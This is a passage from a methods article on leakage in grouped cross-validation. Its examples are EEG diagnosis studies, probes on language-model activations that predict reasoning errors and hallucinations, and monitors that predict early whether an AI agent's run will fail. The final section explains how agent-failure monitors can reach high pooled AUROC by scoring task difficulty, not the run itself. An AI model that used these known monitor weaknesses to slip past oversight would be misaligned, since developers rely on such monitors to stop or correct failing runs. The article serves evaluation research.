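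Even the 0.66 may be slightly too high. Karbalaie and colleagues ranked 624 features on pooled data and kept the best ten before making any split. If the pool included people whom they later held out, those people's labels helped to choose the features, although the researchers argue that fixing the features in advance kept the test data out of the choice.

### Earlier warnings

In 2017, well before these studies, Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors. They found that 28 had split individual records at random, while the other 34 had tested on people left out of training. The median error was 5.6 per cent in the first group and 13.0 per cent in the second. The papers tackled different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited the two groups about equally often, with medians of 9.0 and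 10.5 citations respectively.

Brookshire and colleagues later reviewed 63 papers that used deep neural networks to identify brain disorders from EEG. Only 17 clearly kept each person on one side of the split. Another 39 split by window, three used both methods, and four were unclear. The count of 39 may overstate the problem, because it includes papers that never mentioned keeping people together and papers that deliberately trained a separate model for each patient.

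They also trained a network to detect epileptic seizures in recordings of 14 patients. Accuracy was 79.1 per cent when windows were split at random and 65.1 per cent on new patients, a much smaller drop than for Alzheimer's disease. Each patient had both seizure and non-seizure windows, so the model could not infer the label just by recognising the patient. It could still learn what seizures look like in a particular patient, or recognise other windows from the same seizure.

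Pretraining on large collections of EEG does not remove the problem. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) tested three networks pretrained on thousands of hours of EEG. An earlier study had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 for detecting chronic stress in 17 people, with the same people in the training and test data. That was the best result from four random splits, and the worst was 0.67. When Lin and colleagues held out whole people, the three networks scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

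### Does holding out people give the right error?

Saeb and colleagues argue that a model should be tested the way it will be used in the clinic, so one meant to diagnose new patients must be tested on people absent from its training data. The paper's two reviewers published their views alongside a reply in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Max Little objected to the recommendation, while Gaël Varoquaux supported it for new patients but warned against applying it everywhere.

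Little considers data in which each person has their own typical values and the records scatter independently around them. He shows that voice measurements from people with Parkinson's disease cluster by person in this way, with an average correlation of only 0.06 between one person's successive records. In such data, he argues, a random split keeps training and test records independent, while holding out a person creates a mismatch because the test values come from a distribution missing from the training data. The model may then miss part of the pattern, and its measured error will be too high. A gap between the scores from the two splits could therefore mean that holding out people overstates the error, rather than that the random split understates it.

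The argument about independence is correct, but it doesn't justify a random split for new patients. The averaging example in the first section has the same structure as Little's data, because events in an episode are independent once the episode effect is known, and the random split there still understated the error on new episodes. Each new patient likewise brings new typical values, so the mismatch Little describes will also occur in the clinic. In Varoquaux's formal account, the expected error must average over people if the model will be used on new people, and must treat the people as given if it will be used on known ones. In simulations by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, identity confounding also occurs when one person's measurements are independent of one another.

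Saeb and colleagues tested both splits on simulated data. Each of ten features was the sum of a disease effect, a person effect, noise and a small term common to everyone. They simulated between 4 and 32 people with 100 records each, trained random forests under both splits, and measured the true error on ten new simulated people. The error with people held out was close to the true error, while the random split's error was far below it. The gap was largest with few people and narrowed as the number of people grew, because individuals became harder to recognise. Little fairly calls the simulation a toy model built to show the flaw. By his own explanation, though, the error with people held out should have been too high, and it was about right.

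His point about missing patterns does matter when there are few people to learn from. Saeb and colleagues also trained models to recognise six everyday activities from phone sensors. With two people and two folds, each model learned from one person and was wrong 27 per cent of the time on the other. With 30 people, the error was 9 per cent in two folds and about 7 per cent in 30 folds. Two folds therefore overstated the error of a model trained on nearly all 30 people by about two points, because each model learned from fewer people. The random split was further off. It gave an error of about 2 per cent however many people there were, which with 30 people was about five points too low.

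Little also rightly notes that holding out people does not remove other confounds. If the healthy people in a study are younger than the patients, a model can score well on new people by detecting age. In the Alzheimer's data of Brookshire and colleagues, the patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group. Their network did no better than chance on new people, so it did not benefit from the age gap, but a better network might have. Lin and colleagues similarly point out that even a pretrained network's high score on new people could come from stable personal traits that happen to correlate with the illness in that sample.

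Such confounds need their own tests. Varoquaux describes a study that predicted age from brain scans. Because older people also move more in the scanner, the researchers checked their model on a subset in which age and movement were uncorrelated. Another study held out whole clinical sites to see whether its markers would work elsewhere. Little's suggestion is to run both kinds of split and treat a large gap between their scores as a sign of a confound to find and fix. This helps with diagnosis, but the random split's score still doesn't estimate the error on new patients.

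In their reply, Saeb and colleagues say that with few enough people, a random split would let a model diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. They also concede that holding out people can be too lenient, because developers who see the test scores repeatedly will adjust their models to those people. They propose isolating a test set from the beginning or repeating the study with new people.

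### When to split within one person

As with the fitness watch, holding out people is the wrong test if the model will be used on someone whose data it was trained on. A driver-fatigue monitor, for example, can begin with a calibration session in which its owner provides labelled recordings. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) therefore reports two scores. One comes from splitting each driver's recording and applies to a calibrated device, while the other comes from holding out drivers and applies to a device used without calibration.

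Recordings from a single person still should not be split at random. Neighbouring stretches of EEG share slow drifts and changes in electrode contact, so *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting by blocks or sessions. For predicting how a patient's illness will develop, Saeb and colleagues add that the training data must come before the test data, or the model will be trained on later information about the patient's condition. A calibrated device should likewise be trained on the calibration session and tested on a later day.

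Some devices combine the two, starting from a general model and adapting it to their owner. To evaluate such a device, an analyst can train the general model without any of one person's data, adapt it with that person's first session, and score it on later sessions. Repeating this for every person shows how well the device will work for a new owner after calibration. Scoring the model before adaptation as well shows what the calibration adds.

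Calibration is practical only if the owner can supply labels. Brookshire and colleagues point out that a personal seizure detector needs a large set of recordings in which someone has already marked that patient's seizures. A fatigue monitor needs labelled examples of its owner both tired and alert.

The right split depends on whether the training data will include earlier labelled records from the patient the model has to assess, not on whether the task is called diagnosis or prognosis. Saeb and colleagues hold out people for diagnosis and split by time for prognosis. In *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) suggest almost the reverse, with records split for diagnosis at a particular visit and people held out for prognosis over time. They also note that the best choice depends on the use and on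 how strongly one person's records are correlated.

### The price of having few people

When the data are split by person, the number of people limits the precision of the score. Aggul's random forest had a balanced accuracy of 61 per cent on new children, with a standard deviation of 15 points between folds. Splitting the windows at random gave a wrong score, but the standard deviation was less than half a point because every test set contained windows from nearly all the same children.

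Much of the spread between folds comes from which children happen to be in each one. Aggul also trained four neural networks and combined their answers into one diagnosis per child. The best on ADHD diagnosed 73.3 per cent of new children correctly, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points across the eight folds. Each fold had about 15 children. If every child had a 73.3 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis, luck alone would give a standard deviation of

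√(0.733 × 0.267 / 15) = 0.114,

or 11.4 points. The model may have been equally good in every fold.

More windows would not have made the estimates much more precise. Aggul resampled whole children and obtained a 95 per cent interval of 0.656 to 0.804 for the network's balanced accuracy. Treating the 15,014 windows as independent would have given an interval of less than one percentage point on either side of the estimate. The interval for the best Parkinson's network was 0.553 to 0.716, so it is probably better than chance, but 149 people are too few to show whether it is useful.

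Differences between models are hard to establish for the same reason. None of Aggul's comparisons between networks was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Removing one component from the most complicated network raised its balanced accuracy on Parkinson's disease from 60.8 to 67.2 per cent, but the corrected p-value was 0.41.

Using more folds leaves more people for training, so each model is closer to the final one, but each test fold is smaller and its score noisier. Aggul chose eight folds because five would have given only five paired comparisons between models, and ten would have left only four or five healthy adults in each Parkinson's test fold.

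Leaving out one person at a time takes this furthest. For most of the ten models in Karbalaie and colleagues' study, accuracy then had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across people, compared with about 0.03 across three folds of 24 people. The two figures measure different things. One person's trials all have the same label, and accuracy on them can easily be near 0 or near 1. With 72 people, a standard deviation of 0.34 gives a standard error of about 0.04 (0.34/√72) for the average accuracy. The figure of 0.03 comes from only three folds, so it is a poor guide to precision. Varoquaux advises against leaving out one case at a time and recommends test sets of 10 to 20 per cent of the data, with many repeated splits if the analyst wants more folds.

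*Learning Under Extreme Data Scarcity* (2026), a study of early Parkinson's disease in brain scans of 40 people, drew many random splits by person and also looked for the one with the highest test score, which it presents as an optimistic case. An analyst who drew many splits and reported only the best one would overstate the model's performance, even if no person appeared in both the training and test sets. Reporting the average and spread of the scores across all the splits avoids this.

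### Tuning without reusing the test people

Nested grouped cross-validation means tuning on inner grouped folds, as described in the first section. Karbalaie and colleagues set aside one of their 72 people at a time in the outer loop. They divided the other 71 into three inner folds for tuning, so each inner model learned from about 47 people. If two settings scored within half a percentage point of each other, they preferred the simpler model.

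The chosen settings can differ between people in the outer loop, so the average score measures the whole procedure of tuning and training rather than one fixed model. To build the model for use, the analyst tunes once more on everyone and then trains on all the data.

The procedure took about five and a half hours for the slowest of the ten models, or 275 seconds for each of the 72 people set aside, but about a second in total for logistic regression. Nested tuning made little difference, as every model's average accuracy was within 0.02 of its accuracy with default settings. Karbalaie and colleagues searched only a narrow range of settings, so a wider search might have gained more, but it would also have had more chances to fit the quirks of a few dozen people.

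The inner folds must also keep each person's recordings together, as the wheat example showed. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman tuned their support vector machine on three inner folds but do not state whether each child's recordings stayed in one fold. If the folds split up children's recordings, the tuning may explain part of the model's poor result on new children.

With few people, even a properly separated tuning group can mislead. Aggul fixed the networks' main settings in advance and set aside 15 per cent of the training people, about 16 children or 20 adults, to decide when to stop training. Aggul used the same group to train a small extra model that combined a person's window predictions into one diagnosis. On ADHD the extra model raised one network's accuracy from 59.6 to 70.9 per cent, and a developer who had tried it only on that network would have adopted it. On Parkinson's disease,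 however, it lowered the accuracy of all four networks compared with averaging the predictions.

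## Language-model reasoning: many attempts at the same problem

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and passes them through a stack of layers to produce each word. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations to predict something about the model, such as whether its reasoning will lead to a correct answer. A reliable probe could help identify wrong answers when there is no reference solution.

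Probes are vulnerable in the same way as the EEG classifiers. The activations contain information about the problem as well as the reasoning, and developers usually have the model attempt each problem several times to collect both successes and failures. A probe trained on three attempts at a problem may recognise the problem in the fourth. Probes are nearly always meant for new problems, because a developer who already has the right answer to a problem doesn't need a probe for it.

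### Why attempts at one problem form a group

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) trained a detector to spot wrong solutions that LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an older model from Meta, wrote for school mathematics problems. The detector used the text of the solutions instead of activations, but the grouping problem is the same. Its training data contained 2,568 solutions, a mix of first attempts and retries. When the model retried a problem it had failed, it failed again more than four times in five. If the failed first attempt is in the training data and the retry is in the test data, the detector can usually be right by copying the label "wrong" from the first attempt to the retry. Hegde noticed this during the project and then kept all attempts at a question in one fold.

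The grouped folds gave an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.741 on 1,319 separate test questions. One possible reason for the remaining gap is that the folds mixed first attempts with retries, while the test used first attempts only.

Researchers often score a reasoning attempt at many points along the way, which adds a further level to the data. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, estimate during an attempt whether it will end in a correct answer. One of their data sets has roughly 21,800 checkpoints from only 134 hard competition problems, with four attempts per problem and about 41 checkpoints per attempt. Their default training method gives every checkpoint in an attempt the same label, based on the final answer. They therefore assign whole questions to training, calibration or testing, and use no test question to fit a probe,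 form clusters or set a threshold.

### A stable headline score with a changed finding

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of split in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They used two versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with four and eight billion parameters (4B and 8B). Each version attempted 35,854 hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them four times, which gave 144,000 attempts per model. A probe received activations from two layers at each step of an attempt and predicted whether the final answer would be correct.

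They held out about 30 per cent of the data, first as single attempts and then as whole problems. Under the split by attempt, 97.6 per cent of validation attempts shared a problem with a training attempt. The formula of Guignard and colleagues gives about 97.3 per cent, since the chance that the other three attempts at the same problem are also held out is about 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.

They also wanted to know which kinds of failure the probe overlooks. They restarted the model from points along each wrong attempt, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it still reached the correct answer. They treated a point as hopeless if the success rate there and at every later point was at most a tenth. This gave three kinds of failure:

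- capability gaps, which were hopeless from the start,
- derailed attempts, which became hopeless partway through (their name for these is PIT), and
- near misses, which never became hopeless but still ended in a wrong answer.

The probe misses a wrong attempt if it gives the attempt at least a 50 per cent chance of being correct. The last row of the table is the difference in miss rates between derailed attempts and near misses, adjusted for attempt length, answer position, problem difficulty and the success rate from the start.

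| Measure | 4B, split by attempt | 4B, split by problem | 8B, split by attempt | 8B, split by problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for detecting correct answers | 0.817 | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.809 |
| Miss rate, capability gaps | 0.717 | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.797 |
| Miss rate, derailed attempts | 0.742 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| Miss rate, near misses | 0.469 | 0.490 | 0.522 | 0.466 |
| Adjusted difference, derailed minus near misses | +0.085 | +0.037 | +0.119 | +0.125 |

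When Subhnil and colleagues held out whole problems, the AUROC hardly changed, but the adjusted difference for the 4B model fell by more than half. Some of the AUROC comes from telling hard problems from easy ones, which a grouped split does not prevent. They had decided in advance that only a difference above 0.08 would count as an effect. Both models would have met that threshold with the split by attempt, but only the larger one met it with the split by problem. The split by attempt also made derailed attempts look harder to detect than capability gaps in the 4B model, but this gap in detectability vanished when they held out whole problems.

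An overall score can hide such a change when it affects few attempts. Near misses made up only about one per cent of the roughly 120,000 attempts by the 4B model that they tested with whole problems held out, so the probe could treat them quite differently without noticeably changing the AUROC.

The leak's effect on the miss rates is less clear. A probe trained on successful attempts at a problem may expect other attempts at it to succeed, and so miss more of the failures on solvable problems. Three of the four miss rates for derailed attempts and near misses were higher under the split by attempt, but the rate for near misses in the 4B model was lower. Chance may also have contributed to the fall from 0.085 to 0.037, because the two splits tested different attempts and the 95 per cent intervals (0.061 to 0.110 and 0.012 to 0.064) just overlap.

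A second leak in the same study affected a comparison between two probes. Each probe had to identify, to within two steps, the step at which an attempt became hopeless. One probe was trained on the success rates of the restarted attempts, and the other only on final answers. The 818 test attempts came from a separate collection, but 815 of them were also in the collection that supplied the first probe's training data. In each training run, the first probe trained on about two thirds of the test attempts.

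On all 818 attempts, the first probe beat the other by 6.1 percentage points with one set of inputs and 4.3 with another, and both leads were statistically significant. On problems held out from training, it scored 36.4 per cent against the other probe's 30.4 with the first set of inputs, and 34.0 against 34.2 with the second. Its lead was significant in only one of ten runs, though each run had just 205 to 242 test attempts. A rule that used only the length of the attempt scored 48.1 per cent on the held-out problems, better than either probe.

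### Several questions about one person

A group can also consist of different questions about the same subject. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations, false answers that a model gives as fact. In their main data set, ScientistQA, a model must choose which of two scientists fits a description, and several questions can be about the same person. For the Llama model, one part of the data has 1,077 questions in 335 groups, or about three per person.

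They compared two ways of detecting wrong answers. One was a probe on activations from a middle layer. The other, their own method, blanks out pieces of the question one at a time and measures how much each blank changes the model's preference between the two scientists. It then deletes the most influential piece and repeats the measurements. The table shows the AUROC of both methods, first when questions about the same person are kept together and then when questions are assigned individually at random. "Known facts" means questions for which separate checks showed that the model had the relevant knowledge.

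| Model and questions | Perturbation, grouped | Probe, grouped | Perturbation, random | Probe, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, known facts | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.904 |
| Llama, all | 0.794 | 0.626 | 0.819 | 0.808 |
| Mistral, known facts | 0.824 | 0.681 | 0.846 | 0.867 |
| Mistral, all | 0.739 | 0.585 | 0.789 | 0.788 |
| Qwen, known facts | 0.861 | 0.713 | 0.887 | 0.863 |
| Qwen, all | 0.720 | 0.565 | 0.768 | 0.783 |

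When the split kept each person's data together, the perturbation method led by 0.14 to 0.17 in every row. Under the random split, its lead shrank to at most 0.024, and the probe did better in two rows. A developer using the random split would have seen little reason to prefer the perturbation method, which needs many extra runs of the model for each question.

The probe probably gained more from leakage because it could memorise people more easily. It was a small neural network that took the full activation vector as input, while the perturbation method compressed its measurements to 127 numbers and fitted a logistic regression with strong limits on its weights. Flexible models also gained most from leakage in the health-survey simulation and the knee-injury data.

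The exact size of the inflation is uncertain. Tong and colleagues give the probe's grouped score for Llama on known facts as 0.730 in their text but 0.765 in their table, so the rise to 0.904 is either 0.174 or 0.139. Grouping was also not the only difference, because the grouped scores come from five folds while the random scores are averages over separate test sets. They also say they did not complete this comparison for Mistral and Qwen, although their table has figures for both. The two reversals are therefore weaker evidence than the Llama rows.

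Tests on other subjects support the grouped scores. Tong and colleagues trained both methods on ScientistQA and applied them unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The Llama probe scored 0.677 in one test and 0.753 in another, while the perturbation method scored 0.931 in both. New subjects are a harder test than new scientists, but the results show that the probe's 0.904 did not carry over to people it had not seen.

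### When the copy has the opposite label

Near-identical copies alone can raise a probe's score from chance to almost perfect. Suppose each problem has four almost identical activation vectors, and one coin flip per problem sets the label for all four, so the labels contain no information about the activations. If a random split holds out a fifth of the vectors, 99.2 per cent of the test vectors have at least one copy in the training data. A probe that copies the label of the nearest training vector will then be right about 99.6 per cent of the time. Holding out whole problems reduces its accuracy to 50 per cent.

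Now suppose the vectors come in pairs with opposite labels. Four times out of five, the test vector's partner is in the training data, so the probe copies the wrong label. The rest of the time it can only guess, so its overall accuracy is 10 per cent.

Yen (2026) encountered the second situation in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*. The data came from NQ-Swap, which pairs each question with two versions of a passage, one containing the true answer and the other a false answer of the same type, such as a different person's name. Yen trained a logistic regression on 852 activation vectors from Qwen2.5-7B to detect when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. The two versions of an example are nearly identical but have opposite labels.

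When Yen split the vectors at random, the probe's accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected by chance. Accuracy was 56 per cent when both versions of each example stayed on the same side of the split. A linear probe can copy labels in this way because an activation vector usually has thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on fewer than a thousand examples can fit each one separately.

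The effect is stronger here than in the conversations, where a neighbour's label was only sometimes wrong. Someone who assumed the probe's labels were swapped and reversed its predictions would get an accuracy of 75.6 per cent, nearly 20 points higher than the probe achieved without the leak.

### Choosing a layer

Probe developers usually train one probe per layer and keep the one with the best held-out score. A leak can distort this choice because it affects some layers more than others. At a layer that mainly represents the passage's wording, the probe can do little but recognise the pair, while at a layer that clearly represents the contradiction, it may overcome the misleading copy. Yen concludes that accuracy under the leaking split can't be used to choose a layer.

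Correcting the split did not settle the choice of layer either. Yen's earlier procedure, with the random split, had selected layer 20. Layer 20 also scored higher with splits by example, averaging 88 per cent accuracy against 82 at layer 28, the last. But the probe's eventual task was to detect when the model, asked to break a biography into separate claims, replaced an altered year with the true one from memory. On one version of this task, the probe had an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28. The held-out score measured how well the probe worked on NQ-Swap, where the best layer was not the best one for the biographies.

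Even the 0.98 should be treated with caution. Yen scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions in the activation space, and 95 per cent of the directions had an AUROC between 0.09 and 0.91 at that layer. There were only 170 claims, 108 with the true year and 62 with the altered one, and many of the random directions separated the two groups by chance.

Subhnil and colleagues chose layers more carefully. They judged each layer only by whether the final answer was correct, not by the kinds of failure they would later compare, and they averaged the scores of groups of problems of similar difficulty. Layer 23 was best for both models, but its lead over most neighbouring layers was within the margin of error, so the exact layer probably mattered little.

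### A case where grouping changed little

Sharing a question between training and test data does not always inflate a score by much. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two variants of each of five language models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes then classified activations by the variant that had produced them. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.9997 and 1. Keeping each question in a single fold lowered the AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by no more than 0.0192 for any model.

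This is expected given the design. The same questions appeared in both classes, so recognising a question did not reveal the label, and the variants differed so much that a leak could add little.

The small drop shows only that shared questions were not the main source of the high scores. Zolfaghari also found that this kind of fine-tuning leaves a trace in the activations whatever the training answers contain, detectable with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1 from the first layer. Further analyses suggested that this trace was largely separate from the one left by the wrong answers. But the AUROC fell to near chance when the same questions were paraphrased, so the probe depended heavily on the wording.

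Grouping also matters little when most groups contain a single event. In one of Yen's comparisons, the 67 claims of the rarer kind came from 63 different biographies. Resampling whole biographies gave an AUROC interval of 0.866 to 0.939, almost the same as the 0.863 to 0.940 from resampling single claims.

### Checks before trusting a probe

As with the DailyDialog conversations, the same problem can appear under two different numbers, so an analyst should search for near-duplicates before splitting. Subhnil and colleagues compared their 35,854 problems with three public test sets, ignoring spacing and capitalization, and found no matches. They note that this check cannot find paraphrases. An analyst can look for those by finding the training item closest to each test item, first by wording and then by activations, and reading the closest pairs. Any pairs that turn out to be the same problem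 belong in one group.

The next check is the label-shuffling test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues used on patients. Each patient's records all had the same label, but attempts at one problem can have different labels, so here the shuffle has to preserve the pattern of labels within each group. If a problem has three correct attempts and one wrong one, these four labels should move together to another problem with four attempts. For pairs with opposite labels, a coin flip can decide which member gets which label. With such pairs, a leak pushes the shuffled scores below chance instead of above it. Shuffling all labels individually would hide the leak, because a copy's label would no longer be related to the test item's label.

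An analyst who tests many layers needs more shuffles. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Yen tested 21 layers, and even the smallest p-value was not significant after correction for that many tests. With 21 tests, a single layer can reach the 5 per cent level after correction only if the analyst runs at least 419 shuffles.

The analyst should rerun the whole analysis with groups held out, including choosing the layer, ranking the methods, comparing kinds of failure and computing the final score. The amount of training data and the number of folds should stay the same, so that only the grouping changes. Hegde also added a test to the code that stops the analysis if any input comes from the reference solution, a leak that no split can prevent.

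## AI agents: when a grouped split still scores task difficulty

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in turns. In each turn it calls a tool, for example to search files or run tests, and reads the result before deciding what to do next. A run can take dozens of turns and still fail, so developers build monitors that estimate the chance of failure from the first few turns. Developers can then stop the run, restart it or ask a person to help. Reported AUROCs for recent monitors range from 0.85 to 0.94.

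Agent benchmarks often contain several attempts at each task, and these form a group, as attempts at one mathematics problem did for the reasoning probes. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) kept all attempts at each task on the same side of the split, and still found the usual score misleading. Holding out tasks stops a monitor from memorising particular tasks, but it can still detect that a new task resembles difficult ones. If it assigns a high risk to every run of a difficult task, it will get a good AUROC, even if it can't distinguish a run that is going badly from a better attempt at the same task.

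### Counting the pairs in two tasks

A monitor's AUROC is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run has the higher risk score, with ties counting as half. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example with two coding tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times and solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and scores it by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one. The ten failed and ten successful runs make 100 pairs.

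| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |

The credit adds up to 90, so the AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.900. Within each task, all runs have the same score, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.500.

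The score over all runs is called the pooled AUROC. The within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which both runs attempted the same task. The two are related by

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC,

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the example w is 18/100 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.900.

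In a real benchmark w, the share of pairs that compare two runs of the same task, is tiny. With ten attempts per task, a failed run has at most nine successful runs of its own task to pair with, but it also pairs with every successful run of every other task. If all tasks have the same number of attempts, w can't exceed one divided by the number of tasks, which is 0.2 per cent for 500 tasks. In a collection of that size, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a w of 0.068 per cent. The agent got the same result on all ten attempts at 297 of the tasks, and such tasks contribute no same-task pairs.

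If a monitor's within-task AUROC rose from 0.5 to 1 and its cross-task comparisons stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by 0.0003. In practice, a monitor that can spot a failing run would also do better on cross-task pairs, so its pooled AUROC would rise by more. But a developer can't tell from the pooled score alone whether a monitor can spot failing runs.

Many studies of reasoning probes use only one attempt per problem, which makes w zero. Bulut (2026, *It's the Problem, Not the Path*) rebuilt such a probe on public data with repeated attempts. After four tokens of reasoning, its AUROC was 0.849 over all problems and 0.496 within problems.

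### Scores with and without the current run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections of agent runs. They counted a pair as same-task only if the model was also the same, in cases where several models attempted a task.

| Collection | Agent's model | Runs | Tasks | Task-model combinations with both outcomes | Same-task share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
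| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.0088% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | Qwen3.6 | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% | – |

The predictors were trained on the text of a run's first turns and on features such as message length, error messages, repeated actions and the variety of tools. They were compared with a difficulty predictor that doesn't use any data from the current run and scores it by how often the same model failed its other attempts at the same task. A developer couldn't use this predictor on a task with no earlier attempts, but it shows how high a predictor can score from task difficulty alone.

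Here are the results for the SWE-agent runs.

| What the predictor saw | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Nothing but the task's difficulty | 0.945 | 0.500 |

After five turns, the predictor is only slightly better than chance at telling failed attempts from successful ones at the same task. The difficulty predictor can't do this at all, yet its pooled score is as high as the best published scores.

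Leaving out the current run's own outcome is necessary for a fair pooled score, but it distorts comparisons within a task. In the easy Django task, the failed run's nine companions all succeeded, while each successful run has one failure among its companions, so the failed run gets the lowest risk. Failed runs also get lower risks than successful ones in the hard task, so the within-task AUROC would be 0 and the pooled AUROC 0.81. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues instead gave all runs in a task the same failure rate for within-task comparisons, which makes every pair a tie.

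On SWE-rebench, the predictor's within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from two to twenty turns, while its pooled AUROC was 0.660 to 0.672. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's difficulty rating and subject label, both available before the run started, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826. The predictors that used data from the run scored 0.732 to 0.752 pooled and 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks. A developer choosing by pooled score would pick the labels, which contain no information about how a particular run is going.

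### When a run's own signal appears

The within-task AUROC on SWE-agent rises with the number of turns, but part of the rise could come from shorter runs dropping out, since only 35,554 of the 80,036 runs are included at twenty turns. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore followed a fixed set of 63,657 runs that all lasted at least ten turns. The within-task AUROC for this set still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the increase is not just an effect of runs dropping out. Training a model directly to rank attempts at the same task helped only a little, giving a within-task AUROC of 0.547 after five turns.

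Failures of weaker agents were easier to predict. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC correlated at −0.66 with model capability. It was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The scores for single models are rough because there are only 1,000 same-task pairs in total, about 59 per model. But the same pattern appeared on SWE-agent, where the score after ten turns was 0.636 for the smallest Llama model and 0.569 for the largest.

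The weak early results could mean that the predictors used the wrong inputs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore trained linear probes on the internal activations of Laguna and Qwen3.6, with tasks held out. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. A baseline that used only the length of the run so far beat the best Laguna probe on pooled AUROC by 0.029 to 0.093, but it was also at chance within tasks. With 142 usable tasks, the Laguna test could reliably detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, so a weaker signal, such as 0.53, could still exist.

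These results and those in *Doomed from the Start* (2026) can both be right, though they seem to conflict. *Doomed from the Start* reports that probes predict an agent's failure from the first round of interaction. Stopping runs on that basis cut generated tokens by 60.2 per cent in TextCraft, a crafting game, while keeping 90 per cent of the successful runs. A probe that detects hopeless tasks can save tokens in this way even if it detects nothing specific to the particular attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that early signals in the activations may largely reflect task difficulty.

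They also tested other teams' monitors. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each run to a sequence of activities, such as searching or editing, learns which activity usually follows which, and reports AUROCs of up to 0.94 for predicting failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had to rebuild this monitor from its description, but their version closely matched the published score for complete SWE-agent runs (0.806 against 0.799). After one turn it scored 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks. EarlyEval, whose code is public, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. At that point all attempts at a task look the same, so its within-task score was exactly 0.500, and that score was still below 0.58 at the end of the run.

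### Checkpoints that reveal the final length

Researchers often test a monitor after a fixed fraction of each run, such as the first quarter. This leaks the run's final length, and holding out tasks doesn't prevent it. The first quarter of a 20-turn run ends at turn 5, and the first quarter of an 80-turn run ends at turn 20, so the monitor can get the final length by multiplying the number of turns it is shown by four. If failed runs tend to be longer, that length helps predict the outcome, but it wouldn't be available while the agent was still working.

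Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect on the rebuilt monitor. It scored 0.630 at the 25 per cent checkpoint and 0.566 at a fixed turn, after seeing about as much of the run. The run's final length alone scored 0.614, so most of the 25 per cent checkpoint's advantage probably came from the leak. A checkpoint after a fixed number of tokens gave 0.571, close to the fixed-turn result.

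The remedy is to set checkpoints by the number of turns or tokens the agent has already used. A checkpoint at a fraction of a fixed limit, such as 20 per cent of 100 allowed turns, is also safe because the limit is known at the start.

### Spending a fixed budget

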